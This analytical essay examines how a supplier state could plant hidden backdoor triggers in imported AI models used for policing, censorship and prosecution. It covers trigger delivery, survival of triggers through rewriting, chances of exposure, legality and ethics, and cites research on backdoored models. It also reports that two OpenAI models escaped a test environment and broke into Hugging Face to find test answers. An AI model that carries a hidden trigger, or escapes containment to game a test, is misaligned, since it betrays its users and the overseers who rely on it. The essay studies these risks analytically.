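A trigger could make a model let a banned post through, miss a person in video footage or write something false in a case file. Censorship is the easiest target because anyone can publish a post containing the trigger, but human reviewers and other filters may still catch what the model misses. Causing an error in a police file is harder, but much more likely to put an innocent person in prison.

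The best-documented systems are Chinese, and most run on Chinese models, but they are still a good guide to how another state might use an imported model.

### What the models do, and who checks them

Police use vision models to search video by typed description. According to Hikvision, this takes seconds instead of the hours security staff often spend checking footage frame by frame. The Decoder reports that the newest cameras also send alerts when a crowd forms or someone enters a restricted area.

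A payload could hide someone from a police search of video footage. In *CBV* (2026), researchers trained models to describe people as dogs whenever an image contained a trigger. The models described a girl wading in the sea as a dog paddling in it and left the rest of the description unchanged. The attack worked 82 to 88 per cent of the time on four models, including a small Qwen. A police search that relied on such descriptions would miss the girl, and officers who had stopped watching the footage themselves would not know she was there. A payload that suppressed a crowd alert would be less useful, because officers on the street would see the crowd.

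Censors use language models to flag posts. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a database of 133,000 examples, including complaints about rural poverty and about police extorting money from entrepreneurs, for a model that flags sensitive content. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a system sold by the Chinese company Baidu. The system's models estimate how likely a post is to break the rules, then block it, limit its spread or send it to human reviewers, who handle satire, coded speech and other borderline cases.

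A payload could score a banned post so low that no reviewer saw it. Staff might still find the post while investigating a sudden rise in a sensitive topic, and they would probably find it sooner the more widely it spread. A payload could also block harmless posts. The people who wrote them might notice, but Ryan and colleagues say that users have no formal way to appeal.

Prosecutors use models to review evidence and recommend what to do with a suspect. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case when the model recommends prosecution must explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. Following the recommendation is easier, so prosecutors would often follow one that a payload had changed. A similar system in Anhui province reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 per cent, which may leave them less time to compare the model's summary with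 the evidence. Defence lawyers have the strongest reason to look for errors, but two academics with access to an earlier Shanghai system found that prosecutors told the defence only the system's final recommendation.

Security offices also use models to translate and write reports. A payload could leave out a name, exaggerate a threat or mistranslate a message. According to Anthropic, the Chinese religious affairs office that had replaced its teams of analysts with an AI assistant was producing thousands of investigations a month, far too many for a small staff to check against the sources. The user who wrote to Syrians through Claude without knowing Arabic had Claude check the messages too, by playing an Arabic-speaking expert. If Claude had contained a backdoor, it might have affected both the messages and the check.

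### Getting a trigger to the model

Cutting a system off from the internet does not stop a trigger from reaching it, because the system still has to take in material about the people it monitors. One Chinese operation that Anthropic shut down collected articles and posts from Weibo, X, YouTube, Telegram and Facebook for confidential government briefings. Anyone with an account on those platforms could have tried to get a phrase into a briefing. If officials copied that material to an isolated computer, they would copy the phrase too.

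A particular case file is harder to reach, because the attacker has to guess which documents the police will collect. Mali's phone-monitoring platform gathers text messages, so a message sent to a monitored phone would probably end up in its database, but it is unclear whether the model that writes the dossiers reads those messages. To activate a backdoor through a camera, someone has to wear or carry the trigger in view. The sunglasses and earrings in the facial recognition experiment worked this way, but the results in *CBV* come from image files, and distance, poor light or video compression might stop a trigger from working in the street.

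An attacker who targets censorship can see whether the trigger works, unlike one who slips a trigger into a police file. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, by the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), gives an example of how users detect censorship. After microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing immortality in September 2025, a user of the messaging app WeChat joked about it to a colleague, who never received the message. Another user sent the same phrase and confirmed that WeChat was blocking it. An attacker could test a trigger the same way, by adding it to a banned message and seeing whether the message arrived.

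The trigger also has to survive any processing of the text before the model reads it. A simple keyword filter may delete the post first, and translation or summarising may remove the trigger. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Reformulation is All You Need*, using small models that sort text into categories. They rewrote each text in three separate ways, by paraphrasing it, summarising it, and translating it into another language and back, and then took the model's majority answer.

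| Trigger | Attack success on the original text | Attack success after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 100% | 12% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 14% |
| A poetic style | 79% | 23% |
| A particular sentence structure | 87% | 44% |

Some of the remaining 12 per cent is probably ordinary error, since the model also mislabelled about 8 per cent of normal texts after rewriting. In these tests, rewriting slightly improved the models' accuracy on normal text. A ministry that translates foreign posts before analysing them may therefore be removing triggers without knowing it. But it cannot count on this, because nearly half of the attacks based on sentence structure still worked after rewriting.

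Even an intact trigger may fail if the attacker does not know how the police have set up the model. When Zhan and colleagues moved the trigger to the earliest possible point in a coding task, attack success fell from 20 to 2 per cent in their fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model and from 74 to 34 per cent in the version they had made more durable. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tested a backdoor in coding agents running in different software from that used to plant it. Attack success stayed substantial in one unfamiliar program but dropped more sharply in another. A foreign supplier will rarely know what software a police force has built around the model, so laboratory success rates may be higher than an attacker would achieve in practice.

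### An invented example with 100 posts

Suppose a censorship office runs every post through an imported model and then through a second, independent model. A foreign intelligence agency publishes 100 banned posts, each containing the trigger. To keep the sums simple, suppose the imported model would catch all of them without it, and the second model catches 90 per cent of the posts that get past the first. If s is the trigger's success rate, the number of posts left online is

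100 × s × (1 − 0.9)

The table uses the success rates of Zhan's ordinary and more durable backdoors, 20 and 74 per cent. These rates come from small coding agents that leaked files. Nobody has published comparable figures for a working censorship system, so the table's results are only illustrative.

| | 20% success | 74% success |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that pass the imported model | 20 | 74 |
| Posts that the second model then catches | 18 | about 67 |
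| Posts left online | 2 | about 7 |

The posts that the second model catches could reveal the backdoor, because the two models disagree about each of them and they all contain the trigger. A reviewer who read 18 of them together might notice an odd phrase they shared, and the phrase would be easier to notice in 67. A more reliable trigger therefore gets more posts through but also leaves more evidence. The agency could reduce the risk by publishing only a few posts, or by using a trigger based on style, which is harder to spot.

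Without a second model, or with one that shared the backdoor, most or all of the 20 or 74 posts would stay online until a person noticed them.

### Why not just fool the model?

People already get banned material past AI censors without a backdoor. Law describes how Chinese internet users invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones. Repression makes this evasion harder to counter, because people who fear punishment write less openly, so the censors' models have fewer examples of dissent to learn from. Some protests also give a model almost no text to analyze. For example, demonstrators against China's COVID-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper.

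Programs can also find wording that fools a model with no backdoor. Jiang and colleagues tested four that swap words for synonyms or alter a few letters. One such model sorted 92 per cent of the original texts correctly, but only 5 to 27 per cent of the altered ones. Prompt injection is another way to fool a model without a backdoor.

A weak backdoor would add little to this. If the imported model in the example above more realistically missed 10 per cent of banned posts even without a trigger, one banned post in 100 would get past both models. A trigger with a 20 per cent success rate would raise that to about three, and one with a 74 per cent success rate to about eight.

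A strong backdoor would be more reliable than wordplay. Coded language works only if readers understand it, and programs that swap synonyms have to search for new changes to each text, usually by testing them on the model or a copy of it. One trigger could work on many texts and leave the message in plain language.

A trigger would also be easier to keep secret than a new pun. When a pun becomes popular, human reviewers report it and engineers retrain the model. A trigger that nobody has used yet does not appear in any post, and the model's ordinary work does not reveal it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, on images without the trigger, a backdoored model focused on much the same areas as a clean one.

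The third advantage is that the attacker can save the trigger for a crisis. Law points out that censorship systems are most likely to be overloaded during unrest, when there is more to censor and protesters invent new slogans. A few hours of uncensored posts about where to gather could matter then. In a quiet week, reviewers would probably delete such posts before they had much effect.

A backdoor in the model would not get a post past a separate keyword filter or a human reviewer. It would also be of little use to a large protest movement, because thousands of people would need to know the trigger and one of them would probably tell the police. The attacker could keep the trigger secret only by using it sparingly and mostly on its own posts.

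The ordinary way to corrupt a police file is to plant a forged document or a false tip, which can deceive officers as well as models. A backdoor would instead make the model summarize a genuine document incorrectly, so investigators who checked the document for forgery would find nothing wrong. They would discover the error only by comparing the document with the model's summary.

### Harm to the people being watched

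Sabotaging a repressive system could hurt the people it represses. Something similar has already happened by accident in Xinjiang, China, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor Uyghurs and decide whom to investigate. Early versions wrongly labelled some people "high risk", and police had orders to follow the program without question, according to Ryan and colleagues. An attacker could cause similar errors deliberately with a backdoor that produced false matches.

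The courts would be unlikely to correct such an error. Chinese courts acquitted just 418 people in 2024. In Mali, a false dossier might lead to arrest without trial, since the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented the security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Even a payload that only hid people could harm others, because police might arrest someone standing nearby if the model left the real suspect out of the footage.

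A government that stopped trusting its model would probably keep policing. It could block more posts automatically, including many harmless ones, and people might suffer for these mistakes later. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, for example, sells a system that gives users risk scores and punishes repeat violations more severely. The government could also hire more people. Entry-level censors in China are cheap to hire. Ryan and colleagues found from job advertisements that they most often earn between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Officers who can no longer rely on a database search may question whole families or neighbourhoods instead.

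On the other hand, human monitors cost money, and a state that has to check everything by hand may watch fewer people. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and argues that a slowing economy will make this spending harder to sustain. Sabotage might therefore give people more relief in a poor state such as Mali, where one consultant using Claude did the work of an engineering team, than in China, which already employs many police and censors.

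Dissidents would be obvious people to blame. Reports that Claude wrote for a Chinese state security bureau described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. If the bureau found a foreign trigger in posts about Uyghur prisoners, it would have real evidence of foreign interference to support those claims. Some who shared the posts might have copied the trigger without knowing what it was. Tencent's system keeps detailed records that could help police trace them. The police could not reach the foreign agency, so they would probably begin with the people who had shared its posts.

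## Would planting a trigger be worth it to the supplier's government?

For a government whose companies sell AI around the world, hiding a trigger in a popular open-weight model would probably do more harm than good. Exposure could drive away customers everywhere, and the government has other ways to put pressure on an adopting state. Planting a trigger seems more worthwhile for a government that can give one customer its own version of a model, expects a war, or has no AI industry to lose. No named author has worked through this exact decision. The closest writing covers Chinese models used by Americans, suppliers cutting off access to hosted models, and older kinds of cyber weapon.

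### Access and an option for a crisis

A backdoor could be a cheap way into systems that are expensive to hack. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence has spent billions on breaking into American software one system at a time. It then poisons a single American coding model instead, and flawed code spreads to banks, defence contractors and government agencies. A backdoored model bought for a closed police network would offer a similar shortcut, because the police themselves would bring the backdoor into the network.

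Ordinary hacking is getting easier too. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to find answers to the test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's log of the attack had more than 17,000 events. If AI can do the work of breaking into each system, a backdoor saves an attacker less work, except on networks that hackers cannot reach.

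A government could also plant a trigger in peacetime and keep it for a crisis. In *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev modelled the choice between using a weapon now and waiting, for cyber weapons in general. They found that waiting makes sense when a weapon has high persistence, meaning that it will probably still work later if nobody uses it now.

A model backdoor is unlikely to last long because users retrain and replace their models. If a third of affected users did so thoroughly enough each year to remove it, only 30 per cent would still have it after three years. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how Western developers rely on each new Chinese release as a stronger base for their work. To remain able to use a backdoor, a government would have to plant the trigger again in each release, giving examiners another chance to find it each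 time.

### Doubt without a backdoor

A government may be able to hurt a rival without planting a trigger that someone could discover. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, argues that no certification can guarantee that a model, even a mid-sized one, is free of backdoors. A state that accepts this has to pay for inspections, keep foreign models away from sensitive work, or make do with a weaker domestic model.

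The Hugging Face attack shows a possible drawback of such caution. The company first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed to submit. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but points out that a ban would have deprived an American company of the model it used to defend itself.

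However, doubt is hard to direct, and it usually hurts the suspected supplier most. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, argues that a 2017 Chinese law requiring cooperation with the intelligence services led foreign countries to scrutinise all Chinese companies. A government using doubt as a weapon would therefore do better to spread it about a competitor's models than about its own country's. Even sincere official warnings can cast doubt on a competitor's models.

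### What could go wrong

A trigger may work only once. If it disabled a command system during a war, the victim would investigate, and other states would start examining every model from the same country. A trigger that let an occasional banned post through could last longer, but each use would achieve much less.

People whom the government does not want to harm also use the same weights. According to Fedasiuk, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as its foundation. A hospital that summarises patients' notes with Qwen may run the same file as a foreign police force. A rare trigger is unlikely to activate by accident, but one based on a broad topic could activate for unintended users.

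A backdoor would also put the supplier's own country at risk, since the Chinese army has asked contractors for Qwen. Beijing could give its agencies a clean version, but then anyone who obtained both versions could compare them.

Someone else might also find the trigger and use it, as an intruder did with the Dual_EC weakness in Juniper's firewalls. A rival that found it could secretly use it against companies in the supplier's own country. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimates that outsiders independently discover about 5.7 per cent of a secret stockpile of ordinary software flaws in a year. At that rate, they would discover about a quarter of it in five years. There is no comparable estimate for model backdoors.

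The largest drawback would be damage to the supplier's whole industry. Fedasiuk reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent at the end of 2025. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige, influence and undercutting American companies' revenue among China's reasons for releasing weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* adds goodwill towards China, cloud sales, and attention that helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

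All of this depends on trust. Countries such as Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", according to an analysis in Lawfare. One proven backdoor would make that very hard to believe, even about models from companies that had nothing to do with it.

Banerjee and Aarne's scenario ends differently because the Chinese operatives poison an American model. When the American company discovers the backdoor nine months later, Chinese AI companies gain market share. A government with an AI industry therefore has more reason to tamper with a rival country's models than with its own. A government with no AI industry has even less to lose, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that North Korea would have a strong incentive to put a backdoor in AI agents used by the US government.

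### How likely is exposure?

Suppose 1,000 people examine an open-weight model independently, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the trigger. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63 per cent

With 3,000 examiners the figure would be 95 per cent. A popular model is therefore a riskier place to hide a backdoor, but these figures overstate the risk because real examiners are not independent. Many run the same published scanners and standard tests, so a backdoor that gets past one of them will probably get past the others. If the 1,000 examiners had only 20 different methods between them, and everyone using the same method got the same result, the chance of discovery would be about 2 per cent.

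Examiners also differ in ability, but this raises the chance of discovery. If ten of the 1,000 had a 10 per cent chance each and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one found the trigger would rise slightly, to 65 per cent. If two had a 50 per cent chance each, it would be 75 per cent. A government planting a trigger should therefore worry less about the number of downloads than about a few capable teams, especially a foreign intelligence service with a source inside the supplier.

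Such a service might not publish what it found, so discovery does not always lead to exposure. But the secret can get out without anyone examining the model. If 20 people knew about the trigger and each had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of a leak within five years would also be about 63 per cent.

### When would planting pay?

Planting a trigger pays if

G > C + p·D

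G is the expected gain, which is the value of a successful sabotage multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. C is the cost of planting the trigger, p is the probability of exposure and D is the damage from exposure.

Suppose successful sabotage is worth 100 units and planting the trigger costs 1. If the chance of success is 17 per cent, as in the earlier illustration with five conditions, the expected gain is 17 units. With a 63 per cent chance of exposure, planting the trigger is worthwhile only if exposure would lose the government less than about 25 units. With a 2 per cent chance, it is worthwhile even if the loss would be nearly 800. The decision therefore depends heavily on the chance of exposure, which the government can only guess.

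If the supplier gave one customer a special version, which it cannot do with open weights, p would be lower because the rest of the world could not examine that version. D would also be lower because hospitals elsewhere would not have the backdoor.

D also depends on circumstances. A war might already have ended trade with the countries most likely to be outraged. Existing suspicion could limit the damage, because wary buyers would already have left. The rest might stay, as some of Crypto AG's customers did even after they had good reason to stop buying. But a government could not count on that, because free alternatives to an AI model are much easier to find than a new supplier of cipher machines was.

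The gain from planting a trigger, G, may grow. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to invest heavily in degrading rivals' models while AI is not yet central to weapons, but they expect that to change. They also note that getting caught can damage diplomatic relations and provoke retaliation. Both belong in D, the loss from being caught, alongside lost sales.

### Cutting off, holding back or hacking

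A government can put pressure on an adopting state without a backdoor, and some of the alternatives are much easier to reverse.

| Method | What it can affect | Would the victim notice? | Main cost to the supplier's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in open weights | Any system that still has the backdoor and receives the trigger | Perhaps only after serious harm | Loss of trust in all its models |
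| Cutting off a hosted model | Customers without a good substitute | At once | Lost sales, and customers who look elsewhere |
| Withholding updates | Users who need the newest models | Yes, but the harm builds slowly | Lost influence abroad |
| Hacking the deployed system | One chosen target, if the hackers can reach it | Perhaps not | Work for each target, and diplomatic damage |

A government can cut off foreign access to an AI model within a day. The US order of June 2026 to block foreign access to two Claude models reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company complied the same day. The order made no exception for allies such as Britain, France and Japan, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

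In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) sees the order as a hasty response to a suspected way around the model's safeguards, not an attempt to coerce anyone. Reiners argues that Washington could coerce its allies in less self-destructive ways than making its most profitable companies stop selling. The order still did harm. The European Union's top digital official asked Washington for guarantees of future access but came home without any, and Reiners thinks Europeans may now find Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible.

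Sabotage would presumably cause an even stronger reaction. A cut-off also has the advantage that a government can openly threaten it to win concessions. To threaten a state credibly with a backdoor, the government would have to reveal that one existed, and the state could then stop using the model.

The threat can also be selective. In July, the White House began dictating which companies could use the newest frontier models, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews.com reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

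The supplier's government cannot cut off open weights that a state has already downloaded, but it can hold back later versions. On 16 October China proposed banning exports of 14 technologies and restricting exports of 26 others, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The list includes large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains that the draft covers the transfer of a model to servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model online. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas.

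If China stopped releasing its best models, products built on the existing ones would fall behind but keep working, as Sequoia Capital points out. A police force that uses a model only to sort reports might hardly notice for years. Trivium China (2026) warns that withholding all new models could also badly damage China's own competitiveness, and Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* warns that it could undermine Beijing's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries.

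Russia hopes to sell AI that would make buyers dependent on it even without a hidden function. Under the AI law President Putin signed on 26 July, models that qualify as "sovereign" or "national" must produce their answers in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* reports that the state-controlled bank Sberbank is looking for buyers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The law does not settle whether a foreign government would get a copy it could run itself. If buyers do not get one, Moscow could gain influence through hosting, updates and technical support.

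Hacking takes separate work for each target, but hackers can avoid hospitals and allies. If the victim catches them, it learns that a foreign government attacked it, which harms relations but does not prove that the attacking country's AI models are unsafe to buy. Hacking is therefore the better choice for most purposes. A trigger remains attractive against a closed network that runs an imported model and takes in outside documents.

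### Could a government make an AI company do it?

American law makes it easier for the government to stop a company from supplying a model than to make it change one. The nearest test came in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

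*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two demands the government might make. It might demand the existing model without the contract's restrictions, which the Act's broad wording arguably supports. Or it might order Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand. By default, the regulations also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

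Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Retraining might also force a company to express values it rejects, which could violate its right to free speech. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

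A hidden trigger for foreign customers would go further than either demand. Anthropic could have taken a retraining order to court within days, and a public court case would ruin a secret operation. The best-known secret power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets the government direct communications companies to help it collect foreigners' messages, but it does not obviously extend to changing how a product behaves. The president can authorise covert action abroad but must report it to Congress, and doing so does not by itself oblige a private company to take part.

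Washington would therefore need a willing executive, a recruited employee or an effective threat. Rozenshtein notes that a threat can work even if the government would lose in court. But an American company can refuse in public, as Anthropic did, though the consequences were severe. The administration apparently dropped its threat, Lawfare reported, but then declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government.

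Chinese companies have less room to refuse. Under the National Intelligence Law of 2017, they must "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work. An analysis in Lawfare argues that the drafters wanted to create duties to help Chinese intelligence gather information, as well as to protect the country from foreign spies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) reads the National Security Law of 2015 as requiring companies and citizens to assist all security agencies, though it says its summary is not legal advice.

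These laws do not mention AI models, and it is debatable whether sabotaging a customer's model would count as "intelligence work". Beijing has considered more explicit wording before. Early drafts of China's counterterrorism law appeared to require companies to install backdoors and report encryption keys (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The final law, passed in December 2015, instead required them to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption.

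The exact wording may matter little in practice, because Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and a company would have few public ways to resist an order. That makes secret compulsion more plausible in China than in the United States, but none of these accounts documents an order to put a backdoor in an AI model.

### Would it be legal?

In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a UN norm that states should protect the integrity of technology supply chains and seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. A trigger meant for sabotage closely fits that description, but the norm is voluntary, so a state that ignored it would face criticism rather than a penalty.

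The rule against intervention is binding. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to influence matters that another state has the right to decide for itself. Disabling a country's police computers to force a policy change would probably break this rule. Secretly letting a few banned posts through is a harder case, because lawyers disagree about how much pressure counts as coercion and whether a government can be coerced by something it does not know about.

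A supplier's government might answer that repression violates international human rights law, so no state has a right to choose it. That is a good reply to the claim that repression is nobody else's business, but it does not automatically permit other states to sabotage the system. International law lets an injured state take countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but they must be proportionate, and it is disputed whether a state can take them on behalf of another country's citizens. A trigger planted years in advance is hard to justify as a countermeasure, because countermeasures are supposed to respond to a particular wrong.

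In war, military computers can be lawful targets, but attackers must try to spare civilians and may not use weapons whose effects they cannot limit. A narrow trigger delivered to one army's system might satisfy these rules, but a topic-based trigger in weights that hospitals also use probably would not.

### Could disabling repression justify it?

Philosophers have debated secret operations and foreign intervention, but not this exact case. Cécile Fabre, in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022), argues that espionage is justified only as a means of protecting people from violations of their fundamental rights. By extension, a trigger that stopped police from identifying peaceful protesters might be justified, perhaps more easily than one meant to win a trade dispute.

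Michael Walzer, by contrast, argues in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) that outsiders should usually leave a people to settle its own political struggles, even under an undemocratic government, and should intervene by force only in extreme cases such as massacre or enslavement. A trigger is less drastic than an invasion, so his limits on intervention may not apply in full. But the people under surveillance would not have agreed to the operation, and they could suffer for it if the police blamed them or the model named the wrong person.

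The kind of payload makes a large moral difference. Hiding a dissident's post from a censor interferes with repression directly, while adding false matches to a police database disrupts it by endangering innocent people. Even hiding posts is hard to justify if an ordinary tool for evading censorship would work as well without exposing every other user of the model to a hidden function.

A government that kept the trigger for a crisis would also decide when to use it. It could use the trigger when that suited its own interests, and leave it unused while the police arrested people the government could have helped.
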